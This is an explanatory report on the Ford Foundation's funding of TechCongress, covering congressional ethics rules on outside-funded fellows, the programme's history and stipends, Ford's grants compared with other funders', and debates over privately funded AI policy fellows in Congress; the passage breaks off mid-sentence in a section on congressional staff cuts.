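# Ford Foundation funding for TechCongress and technology talent in government

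## TechCongress and the Ford Foundation's grants to it

TechCongress is a Washington nonprofit that pays computer scientists, engineers and other technologists to work in congressional offices for about a year, at no cost to Congress. Travis Moore, a former congressional staffer, founded it in 2015. By February 2026 it had placed 140 people, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). Much of its money comes from foundations, and one of the earliest to help was the Ford Foundation, a large private grantmaker. Edsel Ford, son of the carmaker Henry Ford, established the foundation in 1936, and it later became independent of the family. It approved 3,716 grants in 2024 and 2025, according to DevelopmentAid's *Top grantees and funding priorities of the Ford Foundation in 2024-2025*. The foundation supports TechCongress as part of public interest technology, its name for the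 field of using technical skills to serve the public in government, civil society, universities or companies.

Each of the 535 senators and representatives hires their own staff with public funds. Typically, a legislative director oversees policy, and a few legislative assistants divide up the subjects the member may have to vote on. Each assistant's portfolio is broad: a 2025 fellow who then joined Representative Jan Schakowsky's permanent staff took on labour, trade, manufacturing, consumer protection, telecommunications and emerging technologies (TechCongress, 2026). Committees, where members work through bills in detail and question witnesses, have their own staffs, one for the majority party and one for the minority. When Moore started, seven of about 3,500 legislative staff had any formal technology training, by TechCongress's count.

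### How a private body can lawfully pay someone who works in Congress

TechCongress fellows are outside-funded. The nonprofit pays their stipends, and they report to a host office, meaning the member's office or committee that takes them in. House rules appear at first to forbid this. In 1977 the House banned "unofficial office accounts", meaning private money on top of a member's public allowance. According to a letter reprinted in the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022), the commission behind the ban concluded that no company or other outsider should pay for the House's official business, and it wanted a "wall" between official and unofficial funds. A 1977 advisory opinion extended the ban to donated services.

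That opinion also created the exception that fellowships depend on. An office may accept a fellow if the programme is mainly of educational benefit to the fellow and gives no undue advantage to special interests. The House Ethics Committee adds that an organisation unconnected with any congressional office should run the programme. Members may choose their fellow, but they may not assign work that benefits the sponsor or the fellow's employer, or raise money for a programme that places fellows in their own offices. In one of the manual's examples, a scientist paid by a drug company may spend a year with the Science Committee if she does not work on legislation that would directly benefit the company.

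The manual defines a fellow as someone in a mid-career programme who keeps drawing a salary from a sponsoring employer. TechCongress's fellows fit that definition loosely, since some are early in their careers and their stipend comes from TechCongress. But the manual also allows interns to take pay from an outside sponsor, and in another example it approves a "visiting fellow" whose stipend and health insurance come from an educational programme in Washington.

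Senate rules cover foundation-funded fellows more explicitly. The Senate Select Committee on Ethics (2021) counts as a fellow anyone in the Senate on a fellowship from an outside body, such as a foundation. The supervising senator must judge whether the programme is primarily educational. Under Rule 41 in the U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, an outside-funded person who works full-time for more than 90 days in a year must agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. The supervisor must also report who pays the fellow and how much, at the start of the fellowship, every quarter and at the end. *Insidious and Totally Legal Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), notes that the House has no such reporting rule.

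These rules explain some otherwise odd features of the fellowship. TechCongress will not place fellows in the same office two years in a row, because a succession of fellows would amount to a free employee. TechCongress' *How to host a fellow* cites the ethics rules as the reason for this policy. Funders pay for the programme to build expertise in Congress, but TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources* tells applicants that a fellow's success depends more on what the fellow learns than on output, a priority the legal test also requires.

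### From a crowdfunding page to a permanent organisation

Moore spent six years on Capitol Hill and was legislative director for Henry Waxman, a California Democrat, handling technology, health care and the environment, according to New America's *Travis Moore*. When National Security Agency surveillance became a major issue, Moore found that he did not understand the technology well enough and knew of nobody in Congress who did. FedScoop's *Congress needs more tech expertise. This fellowship is trying to help out* reports that he had a written proposal the day after Waxman left office in January 2015. He modeled it on the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's health policy fellowship, which brings medical professionals to Capitol Hill for a year.

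The fullest account of TechCongress's early fundraising is *Building Dynamic and Diverse Tech Capacity in Congress* (2023), which relies on Moore's recollections and comes from Siegel Family Endowment, one of TechCongress's funders. Moore took his first meetings in January 2015 and expected funds by March or April, but did not get them until November. In the meantime, he raised about $8,000 by crowdfunding. He said the money itself did little, but the crowdfunding forced him to produce a first working version of the idea. The campaign also led to a profile in the Washington Post, which gave him enough standing to reach a range of funders, including Ford.

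Moore already knew Ford's work. In the Post interview, available in the Daily Herald as *Ex-Hill staffer aims to boost tech pipeline to Capitol Hill*, he cited a 2013 Ford Foundation report to argue that policymakers who lack technical knowledge cannot evaluate what lobbyists tell them. He proposed a pilot with two fellows.

The profile also led to a partnership with New America, a Washington think tank whose Open Technology Institute housed the project and gave it administrative support. They launched it together on 1 October 2015, according to Roll Call's *Bridging Technology and Policy, One Fellow at a Time* (2015). More than 200 people applied in three weeks. TechCongress' *Meet the Fellows!* (2016) named the two fellows chosen as JC Cannon, who had spent 16 years at Microsoft, and John Costello, a Navy veteran who researched Chinese defence policy. It also credited LinkedIn co-founder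 Reid Hoffman with providing seed money and mentioned further partners still to be confirmed.

Ford belonged to NetGain, a partnership with the Knight, MacArthur, Open Society and Mozilla foundations that aimed to bring more technologists into civil society and government. In February 2016, the partners announced five grants worth $1.25 million, and Philanthropy New York's *Ford, Open Society and Others Join in Support of Public Interest Tech* lists TechCongress among the recipients. The $250,000 for TechCongress came from Knight, according to that foundation's John Bracken in *How Knight's continued support for NetGain will help promote a free and accessible Internet* (2016). InfluenceWatch's *TechCongress Foundation* names Ford's NetGain initiative as a seed funder alongside Hoffman. None of these sources states how much Ford itself gave at the start.

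TechCongress left New America in 2021 and became a separate nonprofit. The Hewlett Foundation made a planning grant to help it become a permanent, independent organisation.

### A year as a fellow

For the class that began in January 2026, TechCongress sought up to 20 people, half for Democratic and half for Republican offices, and 16 started. Applicants needed two to six years of experience for the early-career track or at least eight for the senior track, and graduate study counted as experience.

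Selection takes eight to ten weeks. Candidates send two essays, a policy memo and a résumé without their name on it. A technical panel scores the anonymous applications on motivation, qualifications and the ability to explain technology to people outside the field. TechCongress' *Selection Timeline* then lists a 20-minute interview and a 45-minute interview, followed by reference checks and offers.

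The 16 fellows spent their first three weeks in orientation. They learned how bills move through Congress and how committees divide up subjects, then practised writing memos and planning a hearing. Former fellows took them through two cases from their own time in Congress, one on algorithmic accountability and one on national data privacy. On 29 January they met staff from interested offices at an event on Capitol Hill, and they interviewed for placements through February and March.

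Placement works much like ordinary hiring. TechCongress circulates the fellows' names and biographies, offices choose whom to interview, and fellows also contact offices themselves. An office can take one fellow at a time and can make an offer without TechCongress's approval. Fellows do not always get the placement they expected. Victoria Houed applied in 2019 hoping to work on consumer protection and went to the office of the Speaker of the House.

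After that, the fellow reports to a senior staffer in the host office, who is not required to check in with TechCongress. Fellows research policy, help write bills and oversight letters, prepare hearings, and meet interest groups. They advise on technology policy and do not build software for the office.

Senior fellows in the 2026 class serve from January to December for a stipend of $96,750. Early-career fellows serve from January to October at an annual rate of $73,500, or $61,250 for the ten months. TechCongress adds up to $425 a month towards health insurance and smaller sums for relocation, first-month housing, travel and work clothes. A senior fellow who claimed all of these allowances would receive about $108,000 in total over the twelve months. For the 2027 class, the stipend rises to $100,600 for senior fellows and an annual rate of $78,000 for early-career fellows, according to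 a TechCongress job advert (2026).

### What Ford gave

Four Ford grants name TechCongress in their stated purpose.

| Approved | Recipient | Amount | Term | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2017, raised May 2019 | New America | $1,758,000 | August 2017 to July 2019 | Policy research, TechCongress, a Technology in the Public Interest programme and the Open Technology Institute's strategic plan |
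| April 2018 | New America | $1,250,000 | June 2018 to May 2020 | General support for New America and core support for TechCongress |
| August 2019, raised April 2020 | New America, for TechCongress | $1,050,000 | July 2019 to June 2021 | Core support for TechCongress |
| November 2023 | TechCongress Foundation | $615,000 | October 2023 to September 2024 | BUILD grant: general support and organisational strengthening |

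Two of these four grants were solely for TechCongress: the 2019 award, which the Ford Foundation raised by $250,000 in April 2020, and the 2023 award, which it made directly to the now independent nonprofit. Together they total $1,665,000. The 2017 and 2018 grants total $3,008,000, but both also covered other work at New America, and neither grant entry shows how much was for TechCongress. TechCongress's total from the four grants is therefore more than $1,665,000 but well below their sum of $4,673,000. Any seed money would be additional.

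The 2023 award was a BUILD grant. BUILD grants combine general support, which recipients may spend on any part of their work, with money to strengthen the organisation. Ford offers them by invitation to groups it has funded before, according to Devex's *The Ford Foundation's top BUILD grantees*. TechCongress's strengthening money was for hiring staff and making the organisation more sustainable.

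Ford's support was continuous from August 2017 to June 2021. No known grant covers the next 27 months, and none is known after September 2024. Ford may have made other grants, and the current BUILD round runs to 2026, but the available evidence shows Ford only as a past funder of TechCongress.

Other foundations gave on a similar scale. Knight Foundation committed $1 million to expand the programme from six fellows to 16 by 2020 (*TechCongress to promote better technology policy making and leadership in Congress*, 2018). Its next grant, $2.5 million in 2022, was slightly more than TechCongress spent in all of 2023. Hewlett Foundation has given smaller sums more often, with the stated aim that Congress hire its own technologists until TechCongress is no longer necessary (*New America*). Packard Foundation's *TechCongress Foundation* lists two grants, the second from 2026.

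| Funder | Grants for TechCongress | Known total |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | $250,000 (2016), $1 million (2018), $2.5 million (2022) | $3,750,000 |
| Hewlett | $150,000 (2017), $150,000 (2018), $250,000 (2019), $250,000 (2021), $200,000 (2022), $500,000 (2023), $250,000 (2024) | $1,750,000, plus the planning grant |
| Ford | $1,050,000 (2019–20), $615,000 (2023) | $1,665,000, plus a share of two pooled grants |
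| Packard | $450,000 (2023), $450,000 (2026) | $900,000 |

The Ford money that certainly went to TechCongress is about a fifth of the roughly $8.1 million in the last column, and Knight's share is nearly half. Ford's total would exceed Hewlett's listed total if as little as $85,000 of the pooled money reached TechCongress, which seems likely. Ford's total would match Knight's only if more than two-thirds of the pooled money did, which seems less likely.

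In 2023, TechCongress had $3.66 million in revenue and spent $2.47 million, according to Cause IQ's *Techcongress Foundation*, a summary of tax filings. The $615,000 from Ford equals 17% of the revenue and just under 25% of the spending. TechCongress caps each funder's share at 25% of its budget, according to its *About Us* page. Cause IQ also lists $500,000 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, $240,000 from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which has its own fellows on Capitol Hill, and $200,000 from the New Venture Fund.

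The $615,000 grant could pay for seven full-year stipends, or for six fellows if each also claimed every benefit in full. Its term fell mostly in 2024, and the advert for that year's class, which After School Africa's *TechCongress Congressional Innovation Fellowship* (2023) reposted, offered a stipend at the rate of $85,000 a year. Seven full-year stipends at that rate cost $595,000. The advert also offered up to $400 a month for health insurance and up to $5,000 for relocation and for equipment or travel, which would raise the full-year cost of a fellow to as much as $94,800.

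Recruitment, orientation and TechCongress's four employees also cost money. TechCongress placed 24 fellows in 2023, according to its *Applications are open for our January 2024 Fellowships!* (2023), so it spent about $103,000 per fellow that year. That average includes overheads and early-career fellows, who cost less. At that rate, the whole grant would have supported just under six fellows. The actual number was lower because Ford intended part of the grant for new staff, though Ford's entry does not list the amount for each purpose. No particular fellows can be identified as Ford-funded, since general support is pooled with money from other funders.

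## Ford's case for placing technologists in government

Two years before Moore founded TechCongress, Ford and the MacArthur Foundation asked Freedman Consulting, a Washington consultancy, why so few people with technical skills worked in government or for nonprofits. The consultancy responded with the report *A Future of Failure?* That December, Nextgov's *Government's IT Skills Shortage Points to a Future of Failure* (2013) summarized the report's main message that agencies lacked people who could develop, use or even understand technology, and were unlikely to attract them. *A Future of Failure?* is probably the Ford report that Moore cited when he was raising his first money.

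### Too few technologists and too few jobs

The consultants interviewed dozens of current and former officials, nonprofit leaders, academics, company executives and foundation staff. The study quotes them anonymously, with labels such as "scholar" or "former policymaker". An appendix names 47 of them, including a White House science official and a former chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, but nobody whose listed job was in Congress. Many led organisations that stood to gain from new spending on technologists. The study is therefore better evidence of what well-placed supporters believed than of how large the shortage was.

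Most interviewees thought it was severe and said it made public services slower and more expensive. The argument that matters most for Congress is about policymaking. One former policymaker pointed out that governments employ many economists to help set tax rates, and interviewees saw no equivalent for technology. Instead, one scholar said, "everyone who explains technology to a staffer has a dog in the race".

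Interviewees most often cited the Stop Online Piracy Act, a House copyright bill that failed after internet users and companies protested. It is a better example of members of Congress drafting a law without knowing how the internet works than of industry influence, since technology companies helped defeat it.

Interviewees named pay more often than any other barrier to recruitment. One official could offer about $155,000, considerably less than professors earned even before their consulting fees. Interviewees also described low prestige, a culture afraid of risk, and no visible career path. Some obstacles were bureaucratic. One policymaker who tried to hire a data analyst found that the government had no job category for one. Technologists who did join often left in frustration, and younger ones had few senior technologists to learn from.

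Several interviewees expected the shortage to end by itself in 20 or 30 years, as technical knowledge spread, but thought that was too long to wait. They disagreed about what to do in the meantime. One private-sector expert called bringing more people into government "a fool's errand" and wanted companies to build public services from outside. A former policymaker thought it would be far more efficient to teach technology to experienced policy staff.

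A nonprofit leader, speaking about cities, said fellowships were popular partly because they were short, had their own funding and did not threaten unions. But the leader also said that a first-rate team needed full-time jobs and good pay.

A follow-up, Freedman Consulting's *A Pivotal Moment* (2016), drew 26 proposals from 60 interviews and put more weight on the lack of jobs. One government interviewee had seen many more qualified people but perhaps no more positions for them, and blamed leaders who did not understand what technologists could do. If that is right, training more technologists will mostly produce more applicants until employers want to hire them. A free fellow is one way for a sceptical office to find out whether it wants a technologist.

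### Healthcare.gov and the Zuckerberg hearings

Supporters often start with healthcare.gov, the website where millions of Americans were supposed to buy insurance under President Obama's health care law. It malfunctioned badly when it opened in 2013. Private contractors had built most of it, and Freedman Consulting noted that the failure raised doubts about whether agencies employed enough people with the skills to manage such contractors. By 2016, observers described the launch as the moment the public noticed the problem.

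Jenny Toomey, Ford's international program director for technology and society, offered a counterexample in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *More Technology Experts Are Needed for Government and Nonprofit Jobs* (2022). Early that year, the government let people order free Covid-19 tests online. A team of 18 from the Postal Service and the U.S. Digital Service, a unit the government set up after the healthcare.gov failure, built the site in three weeks. It handled 68 million visitors in its first week. Toomey said the project succeeded because technologists had taken part from the start. She added that 31% of federal IT jobs went unfilled in 2021.

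The comparison is somewhat unfair to healthcare.gov, because the test site had a much easier task. The test site needed little more than an address, while healthcare.gov had to check who qualified for subsidies and pass enrolments to insurers. Both sites also belonged to the executive branch. They are good evidence that agencies should employ technologists, but TechCongress fellows do not build software. The lesson for Congress is that oversight requires someone on a committee's staff who knows what to ask the contractor.

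The Fulcrum's *Congress has a tech problem. This fellowship wants to change that* opens with the best-known exchange from Facebook founder Mark Zuckerberg's televised testimony to Congress in 2018. Senator Orrin Hatch asked how Facebook kept going when its service was free, and Zuckerberg replied, "Senator, we run ads." The exchange embarrassed Congress, but it is weak evidence of a need for computer scientists, since any well-briefed staffer can explain advertising. Moore made a stronger argument in the same article, saying that members without technical expertise find it hard to know when a witness is stonewalling them.

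Moore also thinks hearings have improved. He told Siegel Family Endowment that the hearings with a Facebook whistleblower in 2021 and OpenAI's chief executive in 2023 were much more thoughtful than Zuckerberg's, though a whistleblower is a more forthcoming witness than a chief executive defending his company. By his count, the Senate Judiciary Committee held four technology hearings in the two years before Zuckerberg appeared, and had already held eleven in the Congress that began in January 2023. He attributes Congress's interest in AI to the technologists in its offices. They may have contributed, but ChatGPT had come out only weeks before that Congress began, and members would have wanted hearings on AI anyway.

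### The comparison with public interest law

Ford's leaders often compare public interest technology with public interest law, which uses legal skills to serve disadvantaged people and public causes. Darren Walker, then Ford's president, made the comparison in *Future of Infrastructure*, a Microsoft podcast episode. Ford itself paid for much of the early growth of public interest law.

Freedman Consulting's *Here to There* (2018), a memo that Ford commissioned, describes the foundation's support for public interest law from the late 1960s. Ford founded the Mexican American Legal Defense and Educational Fund and the Native American Rights Fund, and paid for law school programmes in which students worked for poor clients. It also funded three studies of how the new organisations could work and support themselves. One of those studies counted about 92 public interest law centres in the 1970s,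 and later researchers found more than 1,000 in 2000. Ford was not solely responsible for this growth, since the civil rights movement had already built much of the momentum.

Ford's support for legal aid in the 1960s closely matches what TechCongress hopes to do. Ford funded pilot programmes that the federal Office of Economic Opportunity used as a model for its own Legal Services Program. Several of the pilots' leaders went on to develop the federal version, and the government took over the funding. Public money made the work much larger but also made it vulnerable to election results. The programme won landmark cases for tenants and welfare recipients until later administrations turned it away from its original mission.

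The memo acknowledges that the comparison between technologists and lawyers has limits. No credential defines a technologist the way a law degree defines a lawyer. Lawyers deal with government throughout their careers, and officials know what they do, while many technologists never encounter public work. Lawyers can also move fairly easily between private firms and public service. A congressional fellowship helps technologists and officials become familiar with each other's work, but it can do little about the lack of a defining credential or the difficulty of moving between sectors.

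The two fields also differ in who employs people, which is the most important difference for Congress. Public interest lawyers mostly work for independent organisations. They can sue the government, and a judge has to rule whether or not officials welcome the case. A technologist in a congressional office has influence only as long as the member wants the advice, and only Congress can be the long-term employer for that job.

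Technologists also have no settled idea of what working in the public interest means. The Ford Foundation says that technology is "never neutral" and wants public interest technologists to advance equity and protect basic rights. TechCongress is nonpartisan, takes no position on issues and places fellows with both parties, so some fellows will work for members who disagree with Ford about what the public interest requires.

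### How a fellowship is supposed to lead to a permanent job

In TechCongress's theory of change, a fellow proves useful to an office, the office sees the value of having a technologist, and Congress then creates and funds a post. Offices get a fellow free for a year, which helps start the process because some were sceptical when Moore began. TechCongress doesn't place fellows in the same office two years running, so an office that wants to keep the expertise has to hire someone.

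The last step can take two forms. In a conversion, the fellow joins the permanent staff, usually of an office that has to find the salary within its existing budget. Congress can also create a new service for all its offices. TechCongress tried to bring that about in 2020, during the pandemic, with a one-time fellowship called the Congressional Digital Service. The fellowship was meant to help committees hold remote hearings in an institution that still required members to drop printed bills into a wooden box. In New America's *Bringing Tech Talent to the Halls of Congress* (2021), Moore called it a "proof of concept". He said that everyone in Congress already agreed such a service should exist, and that TechCongress could take the political risk of working out what it should look like.

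Moore's first model was a "tour of duty" rather than a permanent job. Technologists would spend a year on hard problems and then return to industry. This matched the advice of several people in the 2013 study, who wanted technologists to move in and out of government throughout their careers. After the first few classes, Moore concluded that a year was too short, because Congress takes a long time to learn and fellows were leaving just as they became useful. Maurice Turner, a 2017 fellow, similarly told The Fulcrum that Congress should develop its own experts instead of relying on outside programmes to bring in a handful.

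Moore estimated for Siegel Family Endowment that a fellow produces one unit of work in the first year, three in the second, nine in the third and 27 in the fourth. By that estimate, a fellow who stays four years produces 40 units, ten times as much as four fellows who each serve one year.

This is Moore's impression, offered without data or a defined unit. Output could not keep tripling for long, since a tenth year would produce 19,683 units. But slower growth would also support the case for keeping people. If output grew by 50% each year, one person would produce about eight units in four years, twice as much as four one-year fellows combined.

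The estimate also shows why a foundation might like the model. TechCongress pays for only the first year, so a fellow who is then hired and stays for three more years produces 39 of the 40 units on a congressional salary. But 27 of those units come in the fourth year, and a fellow who leaves after one year on staff produces only four in total. The low pay and missing career paths that interviewees described in 2013 could therefore eliminate much of the benefit even when an office hires its fellow.

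Moore's target was about 60 technologists on Congress's permanent staff by 2026, enough to have one present whenever Congress discussed policy. In 2023 there were just under 30. He has said that success on this scale would make TechCongress unnecessary.

### Ford's other grants for technical talent

TechCongress is one of several programmes that Ford has funded to bring technical skills into government. Some send people to work with public bodies, while others recruit staff for those bodies or train people who might work there later.

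| Programme | Main role | Known Ford grants |
|---|---|---|
| US Digital Response | Lends volunteers to governments | $375,000 (2022) |
| New America's public interest technology team | Sends fellows to work on projects with local governments and nonprofits | $685,000 (2019–20), $2,250,000 (2020–22) |
| Tech Talent Project | Recruits technical leaders for government | $750,000 (2020–21), $84,546 (2021), $100,000 (2022), $1,535,000 (2022), $250,000 (2024) |
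| Aspen Tech Policy Hub | Trains technologists in policy | $531,000 (2020), $500,000 (2022) |
| Public Interest Technology University Network | Funds courses, research and practical training | $4,250,000 (2020–22), $700,960 (2021), $1,151,456 (2022) |
| Design training at New America | Trains congressional staff | $150,000 (2021) |

US Digital Response comes closest to being a placement service. It sends volunteer technologists to help governments during crises, and in the pandemic they helped states with vaccine appointments and nursing shortages. The Ford Foundation gave it general support, although Toomey regarded such efforts as a stopgap.

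New America's team works on projects rather than filling posts. Its first 15 fellows focused on immigration, foster care, and the overlap between criminal justice and mental health, according to FedScoop's *New America unveils a fellowship aimed at building public interest technology ‘ecosystem’*. One fellow worked with local government to map the opioid epidemic. A later Ford Foundation grant paid for more fellowships and projects like these.

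Former technology officials from the Obama and Trump administrations founded the Tech Talent Project in 2017. It asks agencies what they need, then finds and vets candidates, according to the Hewlett Foundation's *New Venture Fund*. Agencies do the hiring, so the project does not depend on government agreeing to pay later. The Ford Foundation funded it to build a nonpartisan supply of technical leaders for federal and state governments.

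The Aspen Tech Policy Hub began in the San Francisco Bay Area, where it teaches technologists how policy works and encourages them to develop their own proposals. The university network reaches people earlier, while they are students. It had 49 member universities by April 2022, and the Ford Foundation funds it through a pool of money that members can use for new courses and research.

Training received the most money from the grants in the table, about $7.3 million, compared with about $3.3 million for volunteers and project fellows and $2.7 million for recruitment. The university network's $6.1 million is more than all four grants that name TechCongress combined. Ford wants technologists in nonprofits and companies as well as government, which explains some of the imbalance. Still, most of the money went to producing more technologists, even though one of the main complaints in 2016 was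 that there were too few jobs for them.

The only other programme in the table aimed at Congress is also the smallest. In October 2021, the Ford Foundation gave New America $150,000 to teach congressional staff human-centred design, the practice of planning a service around the people who will use it. The training is close to what the former policymaker recommended in 2013, since it gives new skills to people Congress already employs. It cost about as much as one and a half TechCongress fellows.

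## Objections to fellows paid by private funders

In late 2023, while senators were deciding how to regulate AI, Politico published two articles about who paid the fellows advising them. Neither was mainly about TechCongress, but together they set out the case that private funders can gain influence by paying people who work in Congress. The articles also quote people who complain that Congress puts off hiring its own experts because it has fellows it doesn't have to pay.

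### The Horizon and AAAS fellows

The October article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, was about the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, had effectively created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation, and each of the three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to get a government licence to work on advanced AI.

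Open Philanthropy has long worried that future AI could threaten human survival. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that this focus would distract Congress from harms that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. She also feared that licensing would protect the biggest companies from competition. Open Philanthropy had given one of them, OpenAI, $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested early in another, Anthropic. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, replied that licensing rules would burden the biggest companies most. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy.

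Tim Stretton, who directs congressional oversight work at POGO, proposed that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest, and should not draft laws or brief members on subjects where the funder could gain. He called Horizon's programme a conflict of interest.

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, answered that the programme pursued no policy goals, did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk and did not direct fellows to particular offices. But in an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Open Philanthropy lists the first class of fellows under its work on biosecurity and the risks of advanced AI.

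Politico found fellows close to important bills but no case of a funder telling a fellow what to write. Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior staff, and Young's said its fellow had little to do with AI. But a funder may not need to give instructions, because an office that asks for an AI expert and gets one who already worries about AI catastrophe will hear a lot about that risk.

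The December article, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023), described a more obvious commercial interest. For 50 years, the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has sent scientists to work in government. That October it added six AI fellows, who went to the Senate Banking Committee and the offices of Heinrich, Rounds, Ron Wyden, Bill Cassidy and Mark Kelly. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the money.

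The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised the company's chief executive, as well as OpenAI. He proposed it to the head of AAAS over dinner in July and then asked friends at the companies to contribute. AAAS said the companies had no say in who became a fellow or where fellows went, and Mundie said he had acted on his own initiative. Stretton compared the arrangement to big banks paying staff on the Banking Committee.

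The AAAS reply deals with only part of the problem. Mundie did not pick the fellows, but he suggested their subject and pressed for them to arrive while Congress was considering rules for the companies he advised.

Horizon now has more funders, and it received $30.1 million from 11 grantmakers between 2022 and 2024, according to tax filings summarised in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz and Tuna's organisations, gave 39% of it. Another 46% came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on money from individual donors, so the filings do not identify the original donors. Horizon says it takes no corporate or government money, according to fundsforNGOs.

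The argument now also covers controls on chip exports, which many people worried about AI risk support. Senator Jim Banks hosted a Horizon fellow and in August 2025 introduced a bill to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, in the Washington Examiner, reports that his office did not answer when asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Horizon told the newspaper that it takes no policy positions and that host offices decide what fellows do. Such a rule would make it harder for Nvidia to sell chips abroad, so the concern here is a funder's beliefs, not its profits. That concern applies to Ford as well.

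### Stretton's test and the Ford Foundation

Ford does not sell technology, but it has views on how government should regulate it. One initiative the foundation highlights is the Civil Rights, Privacy and Technology Table, a coalition that promotes digital civil rights. Its technology director, Lori McGlinchey, called for fundamental rights to be part of technology's design and governance in the foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). Ford has also funded academic experts on AI and civil rights. It and three other funders put $250,000 into expanding AAAS's AI fellowships, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Commitments from Across Technology Ecosystem* (2024).

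A TechCongress fellow who helps draft a privacy bill is therefore working on an issue in which one of the programme's funders has a policy interest. Taken literally, Stretton's test would forbid this work. It would also forbid most foundation-funded fellowships, because foundations exist to advance causes and the broadest ones have interests in almost every policy area.

A narrower test would exclude only funders who could profit from a fellow's work or who choose the subject of that work. On the available evidence, Ford would pass, because its 2023 grant was for technical expertise in the federal government generally and TechCongress chose the fellows. Open Philanthropy's first class of fellows is a harder case, since the funder placed it within its own programme on AI risk and looked for people who shared its interests. But this test would still allow a foundation to pay for congressional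 staff in a field where it also pays advocates.

### What TechCongress's rules prevent

Moore told Bordelon that, as a staffer, he once took his questions about a cybersecurity bill to a big technology company, which made him "deeply uncomfortable". TechCongress now has five rules to protect its independence and describes them as much stricter than the ethics committees require.

TechCongress accepts no corporate money. This prevents an arrangement like the one at AAAS, or at the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation, which in 2023 had one technology fellow "presented by" Google and another by Facebook. The rule still allows money from people who got rich in technology. Hoffman was TechCongress's first funder, and Horizon and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation have since given it grants. The rule also doesn't cover fellows' own careers. One fellow listed in TechCongress's *January 2025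 Congressional Innovation Fellows* had worked at Instagram shortly before joining Senator Amy Klobuchar's office. Moore argues that such people are better able to stand up to the industry because they understand it.

No funder may supply more than 25% of TechCongress's budget. TechCongress could therefore survive losing any one of them, which makes it easier to refuse a funder's demands. Knight's 2022 grant was larger than a year's spending, so it could meet the limit only if TechCongress counted it across several years' budgets. The cap applies to each funder separately, so four foundations with the same outlook could in principle supply the whole budget. Some funders work together, as Ford and Knight did in NetGain.

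Funders have no say in selection, training or placement, so they cannot put a favoured candidate on a favoured committee. They may still influence the subject of a fellowship, as Mundie did at AAAS. TechCongress guards against this by looking for generalists, and Moore said in 2023 that applicants who wanted to work only on AI were a "red flag". In 2024, however, TechCongress announced a one-time AI safety fellowship in executive agencies, with a $190,000 stipend. Democracy Fund's *New America Foundation* describes an earlier grant for a single fellowship within the programme. A funder that pays for one post has more reason to care who fills it than one that gives general support.

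TechCongress takes no policy positions, so it has no agenda of its own for fellows to promote. Its AI safety fellowship came close to taking a position, though. The aims listed in TechCongress' *AI Safety Fellowship* included helping agencies carry out President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and advancing a "flourishing and equitable future". Agencies normally carry out a president's orders, but Republicans might not regard these aims as neutral. Fellows also have their own opinions, which rules about the organisation can't remove.

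TechCongress places equal numbers of fellows with Democrats and Republicans, which keeps it from becoming a recruiting service for one party. This balance does less to limit the influence of a funder whose cause has supporters in both parties. By the Washington Examiner's count, Horizon had placed fellows in nine Republican congressional offices and six Democratic ones, but complaints about influence continued.

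David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted disclosure from Horizon. None of the five rules requires it, but TechCongress does publish fellows' offices and the issues they work on. This is useful in the House, which has no reporting rule.

### The charge that TechCongress leans left

InfluenceWatch, a conservative reference site about nonprofits, argues that TechCongress is less neutral than it appears. It points out that Moore worked for a Democrat and organised training and a conference for Democratic staff, and that New America and Ford, which it describes as left-of-center, helped launch the group. It also objects to TechCongress's "diversity referral award" and its commitment to diversity, equity and inclusion, which TechCongress listed as a core value in 2023.

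TechCongress calls itself "fiercely nonpartisan" and points to its equal placements across the two parties. Its fellows have worked for prominent Republicans, including John Thune, Ted Cruz and Tom Cotton. TechCongress now lists as a core value that "ideological diversity" should be central to its work.

Moore's background is better evidence of his own politics than of the fellows' work. Republican offices interview the candidates and can turn them all down, and a fellow who pushed a Democratic agenda would make them less likely to take someone from the next class. A shortage of conservative candidates may be a bigger problem. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-center think tank, said in Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* that Congress lacks technical talent "especially on the right". Even if equal numbers of fellows go to each party,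 Republican offices may have fewer candidates who share their views. Hammond's organisation runs a conservative fellowship to train existing staff in AI policy.

### Whether free fellows take the place of paid staff

The second objection, which would apply even if every funder were disinterested, is that Congress pays for much less expertise than it used to. House committees had 2,233 staff in 1992 and 1,170 in 2023 (Lenhart 2026, *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About*). Most of the decline happened within a year, when the number fell from 1,947 to 1,258 after Republicans under Newt Gingrich won the House in 1994 on a promise to cut committee staff by a third. Lenhart argues that committees now tend to produce press releases and hearings designed for social media instead of thorough investigations, and that lobbyists heavily influence bills or even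 write them.

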